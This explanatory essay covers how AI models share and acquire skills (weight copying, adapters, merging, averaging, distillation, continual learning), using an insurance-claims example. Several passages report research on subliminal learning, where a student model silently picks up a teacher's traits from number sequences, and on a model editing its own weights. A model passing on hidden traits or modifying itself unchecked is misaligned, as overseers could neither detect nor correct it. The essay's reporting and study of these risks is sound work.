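A vote count can be informative even when the outcome is wrong. If the runs split 14 to 11, the insurer can send the file to a person. A unanimous vote is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned a wrong rule will be unanimous too. The insurer might ask the model how confident it is, but the Princeton tests give little reason to rely on the answer. The tests compared each agent's confidence on tasks it had completed correctly with its confidence on tasks it had not. The agent that did best on this measure was more confident about the correct task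 in 75 percent of pairs. The figure for the most accurate agent was 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

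## Copying a skill from one machine to another

If a model can't assess a damaged battery, the insurer has to train it or transfer the skill from a model that can, because running it 25 times and taking a vote doesn't teach it anything. The four main ways to transfer a skill are copying all the other model's weights, sending a small add-on called an adapter, averaging the changes that several instances have learned, and training one model on another's answers, which is called distillation.

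### Copying everything, or only the change

A machine that receives all of another's weights can then run the same model, with all its skills. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits, which a 400-gigabit-a-second link, a speed found in modern data centres, sends in 40 seconds. Each machine that has received the weights can pass them on, so the number of machines with the skill can double every 40 seconds. If an insurer had 200 machines and one had the skill, all 200 would have it after eight rounds, or a little over five minutes.

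One drawback is that a machine loses what it had already learned. If it has spent a month learning to assess boats, it loses that skill when it receives another machine's skill at assessing batteries. It also picks up the sender's faults, such as a tendency to underpay young drivers. It doesn't receive the information in the sender's context unless the operators copy that as well.

An adapter leaves the receiver's own weights in place. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give its formula:

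W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, which stays unchanged. A and B are two much smaller tables that hold what the adapter learned. A condenses W₀'s input to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers to the size of W₀'s output. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be, and α controls how strongly the change applies.

If W₀ has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold 8 × (10,000 + 10,000) = 160,000 numbers, or 0.16 percent as many. An adapter for a trillion-weight model made up entirely of such tables would take about 0.06 seconds to send.

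This is close to the self-contained skill module that Sotala imagined in 2012. The insurer could attach a battery adapter whenever a file concerned an electric car and detach it afterwards, and a machine that already knew about boats would keep that knowledge. But the receiver must have the same W₀ as the sender, because an adapter corrects particular weights, and those weights do different things in a different model. An insurer that moved to a new version of its model would probably have to retrain its adapters. A low-rank change may also be too simple to hold all of a difficult skill.

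### Adding two skills together

A claim for an electric boat calls for both skills at once. One way to combine them is to add what each specialist learned to the model they both started from:

new weights = base weights + Σ λᵢ × (weights of specialist i − base weights)

The part in brackets is the change in specialist i during training, and the operator chooses λᵢ to scale that change. The sum works well if each specialist's change has little effect on the other's cases, but the changes interfere if both rely on the same weights.

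A model with two weights is enough to show this. It estimates a payment by multiplying the electrical damage by one weight and the structural damage by the other, then adding the results. Both weights start at $1,000. A battery claim has 1 unit of electrical damage and no structural damage. A boat claim has 0.6 units of electrical damage and 0.8 units of structural damage.

The right payment for the battery is $1,400, so one specialist learns to raise the electrical weight by $400. The right payment for the boat is $1,200, and the other specialist learns the smallest change that produces it, which lowers the electrical weight by $120 and the structural weight by $160. Adding both changes at full strength gives an electrical weight of $1,280 and a structural weight of $840.

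| Claim | Base model | Right payment | Specialist | Both changes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,280 |
| Boat | $1,400 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,440 |

The merged model has most of the battery skill, but its boat estimate is worse than before training. The two skills are still compatible, because a single model with weights of $1,400 and $450 gets both payments right. Training on both kinds of claim together would have produced those weights. The sum did not, because neither specialist was trained on the other's claims.

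The operator can correct both payments in this example by changing the scales, multiplying the battery change by about 2.0 and the boat change by about 3.4. But finding those scales requires test claims of both kinds, and with dozens of skills, adjusting one scale for each is unlikely to fix every clash. In a large network, two changes are less likely to overlap because they are spread over billions of weights. Related skills, such as assessing cars and assessing vans, are the most likely to overlap, though in those cases the overlap may also help. An insurer should therefore test a merged model on each kind of claim separately, because one skill could get worse, as the boat estimate did, even if the average result is good.

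The formula also assumes that a given weight does the same job in every specialist. That is a fair assumption if they all started from the same model, but models trained separately can do identical work with their parts in a different order. For example, two models might both pay $1,000 per unit of bodywork damage and $5,000 per unit of battery damage. In the first, internal unit 1 holds the amount of bodywork damage and internal unit 2 holds the amount of battery damage. In the second, the order is reversed, but the payments are always the same. If someone averages the two models' weights, each internal unit holds half of both amounts, and the output multiplies each internal unit by $3,000. The averaged model then pays $3,000 per unit of either kind of damage.

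According to Bostrom, minds need a standard format before they can swap what they know. In practice, engineers can meet this condition by starting every specialist model from the same weights. Uploads of two different people would not share a starting point, so an operator who could copy either upload whole still couldn't transfer just one's knowledge of batteries to the other.

### Many instances learning at once

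Averaging is central to Hinton's argument that machines may overtake people. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. All N instances start with the same weights. Each studies its own examples and works out how it would change every weight. They then exchange these changes and all apply the average:

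new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) / N

After averaging, the instances are identical again and can go on to the next examples. If they average after every small step of training, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one model had trained on all the examples in that step. Averaging therefore saves time but doesn't give the group any knowledge that one instance couldn't have got from the same data. The time saved matters a great deal when the data would take one machine centuries to process.

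Hinton thinks this is why chatbots have so much knowledge. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his lecture in Australia, he said that GPT-5 has only about 1 percent as many connections as a human brain but thousands of times more knowledge. Some of that difference must come from how much text the model was trained on, and averaging made training on that much text practical.

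He has also overstated the point. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article by a physicist, quotes him comparing the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Averaging dilutes what one copy learns. If one of the insurer's 200 instances learns about batteries and the other 199 learn nothing relevant, the average keeps only a two-hundredth of the change, so the $400 correction in the two-weight example would shrink to $2. The operators could instead add the changes at full strength, but then the 200 sets of changes might interfere with each other.

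Another of his analogies is closer to how the method works. In a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, Stellar Moments reports, he imagined a thousand students who each take one course but keep sharing weights, so that after a few years they all know the content of every course. The sharing must be repeated because, after each exchange, every student continues from the common result and can correct any damage the others did to that student's subject.

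One of the Korean article's objections to Hinton is that language models in service today don't learn in real time, because developers train them mostly when preparing a new version. That is true of present products, but it is no reason to think that developers couldn't update them more often.

OhmyNews also points out that one copy may want to raise a weight that another wants to lower. This happens in all training, since examples often pull the same weight in opposite directions. The opposing changes cancel, and later rounds adjust other weights to suit both examples, as $1,400 and $450 did for the battery and the boat. The objection is stronger when the lessons contradict each other. If one customer tells one copy that a garage is honest and another customer tells a second copy that it is crooked, no set of weights can make both statements true, so somebody has to decide which lesson to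 keep.

Copies on different hardware round their sums differently, so they don't do exactly the same thing. This is the article's other objection, but the method doesn't need identical answers. The instances train on different examples anyway, and after each exchange they can all load the same file of weights.

Distance is a more serious obstacle. Suppose one step of training takes ten seconds of computing. If instances of a trillion-weight model exchange all their changes after every step, even a 400-gigabit link adds at least 40 seconds, so the machines spend at least four fifths of their time waiting. Over a one-gigabit office connection, each exchange would take almost four and a half hours.

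The operators can have the instances exchange their changes less often. If each instance takes 500 steps on its own between exchanges, exchanging over the fast link adds less than 1 percent to the total time. But the instances grow different from each other during those 500 steps, so averaging their changes no longer gives the same result as training one model on everything. The longer they train alone, the more the averaging resembles merging specialized models after their training is finished, with the same risk of interference.

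### Hardware that nobody could copy

Everything described so far depends on engineers' choice to build chips so precisely that the same program gives practically the same results on any of them. Hinton points out that this takes a lot of energy and careful manufacturing. The benefit is that if every computer running a model broke, its owners could load the stored weights onto new ones.

Hinton argues that engineers could give this up for machines that learn what to do. They could use analog circuits, which compute with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, and let each machine learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts. Such a machine might use very little power and be cheap to make. It would need a learning procedure that worked without an accurate description of those parts. Hinton was already presenting one in a May 2023 lecture, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*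 (2023), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

However, the machine's knowledge would be specific to its own hardware, so loading its weights into another machine with different quirks would not reproduce its abilities. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. The only way to save it would be to have a newer machine imitate the older one's outputs, which he describes as "a slow and painful process".

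He thinks human brains are in this position. A person's connections suit that person's neurons and would be useless in anyone else's head, so people have to teach each other by talking and showing. On this account, digital minds are better at transferring skills because they are digital, not because they are artificial. An artificial mind that ran on mortal hardware would have to learn from teachers too, and if cheap, low-power analog machines ever replaced digital ones, the advantage would mostly disappear.

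It might not disappear completely. In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous forum writer the gears to ascension (2023) agreed that an exact structural copy wouldn't behave exactly like the original, because the original had learned to make use of its own errors. But the writer suggested that an engineer might scan the chip, use a trained model to convert the scan for a new chip, and then have the copy learn from the original's outputs. The writer thought this would "maybe" work better than imitation alone. No such scanner or converter exists for a machine of this kind, so the proposal is a guess about future engineering. Still, it illustrates how a skill could be hard to copy perfectly but much easier to copy than to learn from scratch.

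Hinton also favours digital machines because backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change, scales up much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concludes from this and the copying argument that large digital systems are probably far better than biological ones at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. The equal-skill claim depends only on the copying argument.

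### Learning from another model's answers

Digital machines can also learn by imitation, which mortal machines would have to rely on. In distillation, a teacher model that has the skill answers many questions. A student model answers the same questions, and training changes its weights to bring its answers closer to the teacher's.

The teacher and student models don't need to share weights or a design. If the teacher supplies text, the student only needs to be able to read it, so a small, cheap model can learn from a large one, and a new version can learn from the one it replaces. If both models divide text into the same tokens, the teacher can also supply the probabilities it gave to each possible token. These are more informative than the text alone, because a report that calls a battery a total loss reads the same whether the teacher gave that verdict a probability of 51 percent or 99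 percent.

Copying loses anything the teacher's answers didn't show. If none of the practice claims involves a flooded battery, the student may not know what to do with one, even if the teacher does. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, at least those frequent enough to form a pattern.

Another problem arises when the student has to act rather than answer. Genewein and colleagues cite *Shaking the foundations* (2021) when they caution against relying on somebody else's record. The paper explains that a model that learns to predict an expert's actions may later mistake its own actions for evidence about the task. This can happen whenever the expert acted on information missing from the record.

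Take an experienced claims agent that knows which garages are honest from years of dealing with them. Half of them are. It pays the honest ones immediately and always investigates the others, but never writes down why. In its records, every garage that got an immediate payment was honest. A student trained on these records can't tell the garages apart, so it copies the overall pattern and pays half of them immediately, more or less at random. Once it has paid one, it reads its own payment in the context and concludes that the garage must be honest, because that was always true in the records:

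P(honest | the expert paid) = 100%

P(honest | the student paid) = 50%

The student may then approve the garage's later invoices too. *Shaking the foundations* calls such mistaken conclusions delusions. The remedy is to treat the student's actions as interventions, so the student may learn from what happens after it pays a garage but not from the fact that it paid. One way to teach this is to let the student act on its own and train it on what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches. This requires an expert who is available to answer, so old records aren't enough.

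The problem doesn't arise if the record contains everything the expert acted on, and according to the paper it may be minor in many domains. For example, a record of a translator who works only from the text on the page leaves little out. Copying all the weights also avoids the problem, as long as the expert's knowledge of the garages is in its weights and not in notes that aren't copied.

Distillation can also pass on things that nobody chose to teach. Researchers reported in 2025 that a model could pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentioned them, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models. They told the teacher model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, which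 left 10,000 examples. They used these to train a student model that had never seen the instruction about the animal, then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

Before training, the students named wolves 8.9 percent of the time. After training, the best result with the model's usual opening instruction, which says that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant, was 50.4 percent. Other researchers have proposed that this happens because a model's tokens are entangled, so training it to favour certain numbers unavoidably makes some unrelated words more likely. Copies of the same model would share these entanglements, but models with different starting weights probably would not. Hidden traits should therefore pass mainly between closely related models, which are also the ones that can most easily share skills.

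The effect was fragile. The 50.4 percent came from an adapter of rank 32. At rank 2, the student named wolves only 1 percent of the time, and at rank 256, 22 percent. The best rank for cats was 8, and the effect never appeared for dolphins. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they asked about animals without the opening instruction. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed or greatly weakened it.

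Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on traits, which is only partly reassuring for an employer. Adapters are popular because they are cheap, so many companies would train their students in the way that produced the effect. The strength of the effect also varied so much with minor settings that a company could find no effect in one version of a student and wrongly assume the next version was free of it too. The effect is also reliable in some OpenAI models that customers can train only through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works, so it isn't clear that the same explanation applies. Still, a fondness for wolves is a much simpler trait than a hidden goal or a way of judging claims, and these experiments don't show that such complex traits can pass through lists of numbers.

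### Forty seconds and a hundred bits

Hinton often compares these methods with human speech. Stellar Moments reports that in his Australian lecture he estimated that a sentence conveys about 100 bits from one person to another, while two digital agents can share a billion bits by averaging their connection strengths, ten million times as much. His figures vary. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, which would make the ratio ten billion. According to the abstract of a 2025 lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, digital minds are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. In the Queen's University lecture, he said billions.

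The contrast looks even greater for the trillion-weight model, whose 16 trillion bits equal 160 billion sentences of 100 bits each. The link sends them all in 40 seconds, while a person speaking one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 25,000 years.

But the two numbers measure different things. A sentence of 90 characters takes up about 720 bits as plain text, so the estimate of 100 bits presumably counts only the information that a listener who knows the language couldn't guess in advance. The 16 trillion bits are the size of a file. An untrained model with random weights and no skills could take up just as many bits and take the same 40 seconds to send.

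Even in a trained model, most of those bits are unrelated to the skill the insurer wants to move. If the receiver already has the base model, an adapter might add the knowledge of batteries with less than a six-hundredth of the data. A sentence can take even less data. "Treat any swollen battery as a total loss" could change thousands of decisions, because the listener already knows what a battery is, what swelling looks like and how to write off a car.

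Distillation shows that the time a skill takes to transfer depends little on the number of bits. If a teacher model writes 10,000 sample decisions of 1,000 tokens each, the text comes to about 40 million bytes.

| Method | Data sent | Time on a 400-gigabit link | Work left for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all the weights | 2 trillion bytes | 40 seconds | Load the weights |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 3.2 billion bytes | 0.06 seconds | Attach it to the same base model |
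| One exchange of weight changes | 2 trillion bytes | 40 seconds | Apply the average and keep training |
| Distillation from text | 40 million bytes | Less than 0.001 seconds | Train on all the examples |

Distillation sends the least data, but the student still has to do all its training after the data arrives. Copying the weights sends 50,000 times as much, and the receiver then has almost nothing left to do. For an employer, the time the receiver takes to become as good at the job as the sender is a more useful comparison than the amount of data sent.

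Human teaching is closest to distillation. A teacher who spoke one sentence every five seconds for the 1,410 good working hours in a year would say about a million sentences. At 100 bits each, that is about 13 million bytes, less than a third of the text in the distillation example. The learner has to supply the rest from what she already knows and from her own practice.

Practice takes up much of the time in the longest kinds of training. In the United States, a surgeon spends four years at medical school and at least five more as a resident, treating patients under supervision. Slow transfer of knowledge isn't the only reason this takes nine years, because residents do useful work while they learn, and licensing rules fix part of the schedule. Comparing the nine years with 40 seconds is also unfair, because the 40 seconds leave out the time the first machine took to learn. But once one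 surgeon has mastered an operation, the next still needs most of the nine years, whereas a second machine needs a few minutes.

Unlike copying weights, speech works between minds that are wired differently. A surgeon can teach anyone who speaks her language. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that the limits of human communication are useful. Because people can say so little of what they think, they have to form abstractions and detailed models of each other to be understood. Machines that could copy files to each other might never need to do this. If he is right, a group of machines could share a skill in seconds without any of them putting it into a form that a differently built mind could use. Language models have learned many human abstractions from human text, which counts somewhat against his worry, but Genewein and colleagues leave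 open whether that is enough.

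## Learning a new skill on the job

One machine has to learn the battery skill before the insurer can copy it to 199 others. The earlier calculation allowed six weeks for this, the same as for a human claims handler, but present models don't learn the way she does. A model's weights are ordinarily the same in its sixth month of service as on its first day. By her sixth month, the claims handler has settled several hundred claims. She knows which garages pad their estimates and which photographs deserve a second look, and she no longer makes the mistakes her manager pointed out in her first week.

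According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026), developers adjust a model's weights in large batches before release and then freeze them. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember a customer, its software has saved some text in a separate database and put it back into the context. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that most deployed systems don't update their weights during use. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, such a system may accumulate logs and documents but is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

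The leading models seem to have worked much the same way later in 2026. In June, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 with several kinds of memory, including the full history of earlier work, a notepad and a playbook of lessons. These three store text and don't change the model's weights. In September, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that AI might fail to transform the world by 2036 if, among other things, nobody solved continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended), though he thought this unlikely. Laboratories may have systems of this kind that they don't sell, so public evidence can't show what is possible inside those laboratories.

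Freezing the weights also protects the owner. Transformer points out that if a model learned from every user's feedback, some users would teach it to be racist. A claims agent that learned this way might pick up habits from customers trying to get more money out of it.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

Even if the insurer wanted its model to learn from every claim, training it on new claims could make it worse at old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on one task changes them without accounting for the effect on the others.

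The two-weight model that estimated payments for batteries and boats can show this. Its battery estimate depends only on the electrical weight, while its boat estimate depends on both weights. The right payments are again $1,400 for the battery and $1,200 for the boat. This time, a single model learns batteries first and then boats, always making the smallest change that gets the current claim right.

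| Training so far | Electrical weight | Structural weight | Battery estimate | Boat estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Batteries | $1,400 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,640 |
| Batteries, then boats | $1,136 | $648 | $1,136 | $1,200 |
| Batteries again | $1,400 | $648 | $1,400 | $1,358 |
| Boats again | $1,305 | $521 | $1,305 | $1,200 |

Learning about boats undid about two thirds of what the model had learned about batteries. The boat estimate was too high, so training lowered both weights, but the boat claim contained no information about how the electrical weight affected battery estimates.

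There are at least two ways to repair the damage. One is to keep going back to the old claims, which researchers call replay. After each full round, the battery error falls to 36 percent of its previous size, from $264 to $95 and then to $34. Another is to freeze the electrical weight once the model has learned batteries. Training on boats then changes only the structural weight, which drops to $450, and both estimates are exactly right.

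*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes both methods. Replay can use stored examples or imitations of them. Developers can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks instead of freezing weights completely. They can also give each task some weights of its own, or steer each update in a direction that does little harm to what the model learned before.

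But protecting old skills makes it harder to learn new ones. If battery prices rise and the right payment becomes $1,700, a model with a frozen electrical weight can't learn the new amount. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity (openness to change). No single level of protection is right for every lesson, because only some old knowledge is still true.

Human brains seem to handle this by dividing the work between two regions. *Transformer* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap between them, while the neocortex, which works more like an artificial network, changes gradually. People still forget, but usually not all at once.

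Large language models do lose some of their earlier abilities when they are trained further. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on instructions reduced models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones lost more. In other experiments, training on a series of new tasks made models worse at following instructions and weakened their safety training. Some of the loss may be only apparent, however. One group found that they could recover part of it, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the old task.

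Developers can teach a model new material without retraining it on everything it has already learned, although Transformer claims that full retraining is necessary. Hou and colleagues describe a cheaper method that mixes a small amount of the original data with the new and adjusts the pace of training. Models of up to ten billion weights trained this way absorbed new text with almost no loss on the old. An insurer that kept a sample of its old claims could therefore limit how much its model forgot, but only if it knew which old skills it wanted to keep and tested for them.

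### Notes between sessions

The simplest substitute for updating a model's weights is a note. At the end of a session, the model writes down what it has learned, the harness saves the text, and the next session begins with that text in the context. Another instance can use the note as soon as it has the file, even if it runs on a different company's model, but the note contains only what its writer thought worth mentioning.

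Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, describes using Claude Code in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). It would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement. He had a similar experience writing essays with a model. Its first few suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he showed it his own version of a paragraph. It lost that sense of his style when the session ended.

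Saving the whole session instead of a summary would avoid this for a while. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. If each insurance claim took up 20,000 tokens, it would have room for 100 claims, and a handler who settled five a day would fill it in a month. As Chen and colleagues point out, a long context also differs from a long memory, because it doesn't help the next session if every session starts blank.

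To find out whether notes help, researchers need more than a rising success rate. The later tasks may be easier, or they may contain hints that any model could use. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the same tasks with and without the accumulated memory and taking the difference:

contribution of memory = success with memory − success after a reset

Suppose an agent that keeps notes settles 60 percent of its first hundred claims correctly and 75 percent of its second hundred. If an agent with no memory gets 72 percent of the second hundred right, the notes added only three percentage points.

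*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested Qwen-32B, a model of moderate size, with and without a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts. The agent had to carry out chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular message. It completed 46.5 percent of three-step chains with the playbook and 32.4 percent without it. The playbook helped at every chain length tested, but success still fell almost to zero on chains of ten steps.

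A model can also forget skills that are stored as text. The same researchers had Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, practise three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company accounts, and biology. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions after each round of practice and leaves its weights unchanged. Accuracy on the accounts questions rose by almost 40 percent while the model practised them, then fell nearly all the way back once it moved on to biology, because the new instructions had displaced the useful parts of the old ones. At least with text, this damage is easy to prevent, because the operator can save the old instructions and restore them for the next accounts question.

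### Searching a larger memory

A searchable memory does this automatically. The harness stores every file, looks for passages that seem relevant to the current case and copies them into the context. The store can grow without limit and keeps the original wording. All 200 of the insurer's instances can search a file as soon as someone adds it.

A search finds what somebody wrote down, but it can miss a pattern that appears only across many files. Suppose a garage adds half an hour of labour to every invoice. No single invoice looks suspicious, and a search for "dishonest garage" finds nothing. A human handler who has read fifty of the invoices may begin to distrust the garage before she can explain why. A machine that has processed fifty invoices will miss the pattern unless it reads them together and records a conclusion.

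Training new facts into a model's weights may help it answer questions that draw on several events. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a test by researchers at Georgia Tech, who invented elections, disasters and football results for 2030 to 2035 so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. Their method, Synapse, uses another model to turn the new events into articles and practice questions, then trains the model on them. A Gemma 3 model trained this way answered 79 percent of questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for one of the best alternative methods. Its advantage was greatest on questions that required connecting several events. But the trained models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and ordinary database search did better on those. An insurer would therefore want to keep policy limits in a database even if its model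 could learn.

### Skill files

A skill file is a written lesson in how to do a type of work. It is usually a folder with a page or two of instructions, and sometimes programs, templates and examples. The harness shows the agent a short description of each folder, and the agent opens the ones it needs. The main instructions have a median length of about 1,200 tokens. Skill files work with different models. A file headed "How to assess a damaged battery" needs only a model that can read it and use its tools, while an adapter for the battery skill needs the right base weights.

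*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such files help. Its 87 tasks came from fields such as finance, engineering and natural science, and most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Human contributors supplied skill files with general expertise, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the files, aiming for three attempts at each task.

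The skill files raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, probably because the models already knew more of the mathematics they needed. With the files, the weaker MiniMax M2.7 succeeded 34.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them.

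Short and standard-length files added about 20 points, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files, often because the files prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research in which agents with a large library of files failed partly because they chose the wrong ones.

Whether a machine can write the skill file itself matters more for the argument about copying. Li and colleagues tested this on three of the combinations by having the agent write its own skill files and then attempt the task with only those files.

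| Agent | Success without files | Change with its own files | Change with supplied files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

All three did worse with their own files than with none. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, sometimes it wrote them instead of working on the task, and sometimes its advice was wrong but stated with confidence. *SoK* (2026) reports an average effect of only −1.3 points in an earlier round of the test. The models and conditions may have differed between the rounds, so the larger loss in the later one doesn't show that models have become worse at teaching.

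The result is also weaker evidence about learning on the job than it seems. The agents wrote their files before they tried the task, so they had no experience to record. A claims handler would also gain little from a manual on batteries that she wrote before her first battery claim. The email agent's playbook was based on earlier attempts, and it did help. Agents can therefore write down useful lessons from experience in at least some kinds of work, but they are poor at producing expertise they don't yet have.

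Some skills can't be taught through written instructions alone. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and has the next student try to play from those notes. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Assessing a dent from a photograph may be partly like this. An experienced handler can tell that something is wrong with a picture without being able to say what, and telling a beginner to look for pictures that seem wrong won't help.

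### Retraining at intervals

Retraining can pass on some of this knowledge that is hard to put into words. Every few months, the insurer could collect the claims its machines had handled, add the correct outcomes, mix in older examples to limit forgetting, and train a new version. A network trained on thousands of photographs with the right decisions can learn the pattern without anyone describing it. All instances benefit, but only once the new version is ready.

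Training a model requires someone to supply the right answers. Patel's video editors became very good without anyone building practice exercises for each part of the job. They noticed small things and thought about what his audience liked. To teach a model the same preferences, a company first has to turn them into examples or scores.

The best training method also depends on how the work is changing. In the test with three unrelated subjects, only the method SDFT left all three scores at or above where they began. SDFT trains the model on the new subject while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version. This constraint was a weakness when researchers trained Qwen3-8B on facts that had changed in Wikipedia from one month to the next. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. GRPO, which has the model try several answers and rewards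 the right ones, improved on the new facts by 1.6 points on average without a matching loss on the old ones.

The order reversed again when the model had to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise. Such reports contain only weak clues, so a single right guess is mostly luck. GRPO's accuracy fell, apparently because the model had learned from lucky guesses, while SDFT's rose from near 50 percent to about 62 percent on later years. These results come from a small model that doesn't reason before answering, so the ranking might change with a larger one. But an insurer faces all three kinds of change, with new types of vehicle, new prices and slow shifts in what customers claim for.

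### Patel and his critics

Several writers treat the lack of continual learning as the main difference between present systems and a human-level mind. Voss and Jovanović list "real-time, life-long learning" among the hard requirements for AGI. They object that nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from training in advance and that new training can destroy old skills. Both observations still hold for the models on sale. They are a less convincing reason to think language models can never learn this way, because replay and related methods have reduced forgetting without a new kind of AI.

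In June 2025, Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. Models could already do parts of his own work moderately well, but he still hired people because they improved. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences as well as a human editor would.

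He also thought that solving the problem would make copying far more powerful. If instances across the economy learned different jobs and pooled what they learned, one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if its algorithms didn't improve further.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about usefulness, arguing in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models stuck at their current level would still transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models could do. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, as predicting that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, argues more modestly that models are getting better at writing notes and finding information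 in long contexts, that laboratories already train for this, and that the result should be quite useful during 2026 and 2027 if the trend continues.

The skill-file results partly support these critics. A few pages of text produced a large gain, almost 17 points, without any change to the weights. But people supplied the text, and agents with it still failed about half the tasks. For notes to replace learning, models would have to write good ones from their own experience, including experience that is hard to put into words. The playbook result is encouraging but comes from a narrow task.

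Others expect learning in the weights to arrive soon. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that if existing techniques work at a larger scale, AGI may be closer than expected. One of the best-known techniques is Google's Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly while others hold steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". The largest model built with it had 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't measure whether the model could learn new skills in real settings.

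A newer result is more striking but has the same weakness. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and some graded answers to mathematics problems. The model could test changes to itself before submitting one, and in eight sessions it submitted three changes and withdrew five. The best raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate as a worker's do. Three smaller models either made no change or broke themselves, and nobody had independently repeated the experiment by late November.

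These results fit Patel's later view better than his first scenario or Douglas's prediction. In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected laboratories to release early forms of continual learning in 2026 but thought human-level versions might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to learning from examples in the context, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers are still improving. On this view, the first laboratory to make progress wouldn't gain a large lead over the others. His timeline is still only a judgement, but nothing published in 2026 shows a leading model that learns a job from months of practice.

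### Learning makes copies differ

Patel's idea of a pooled mind requires each instance to learn from its own work and all instances to be able to combine what they know. These requirements conflict, because instances that learn different things stop being identical.

Two instances can learn the same lessons and still end up different if they learn them in a different order. The two-weight model that learned batteries and then boats ended with weights of $1,136 and $648. It gets boats right but underpays for a battery by $264. An instance that learned boats first would end with $1,400 and $840, and would get batteries right but overpay for a boat by $312. Averaging their weights halves both errors but still gets both claims wrong. Two hundred instances that each spent six months on different claims would have far more differences to reconcile.

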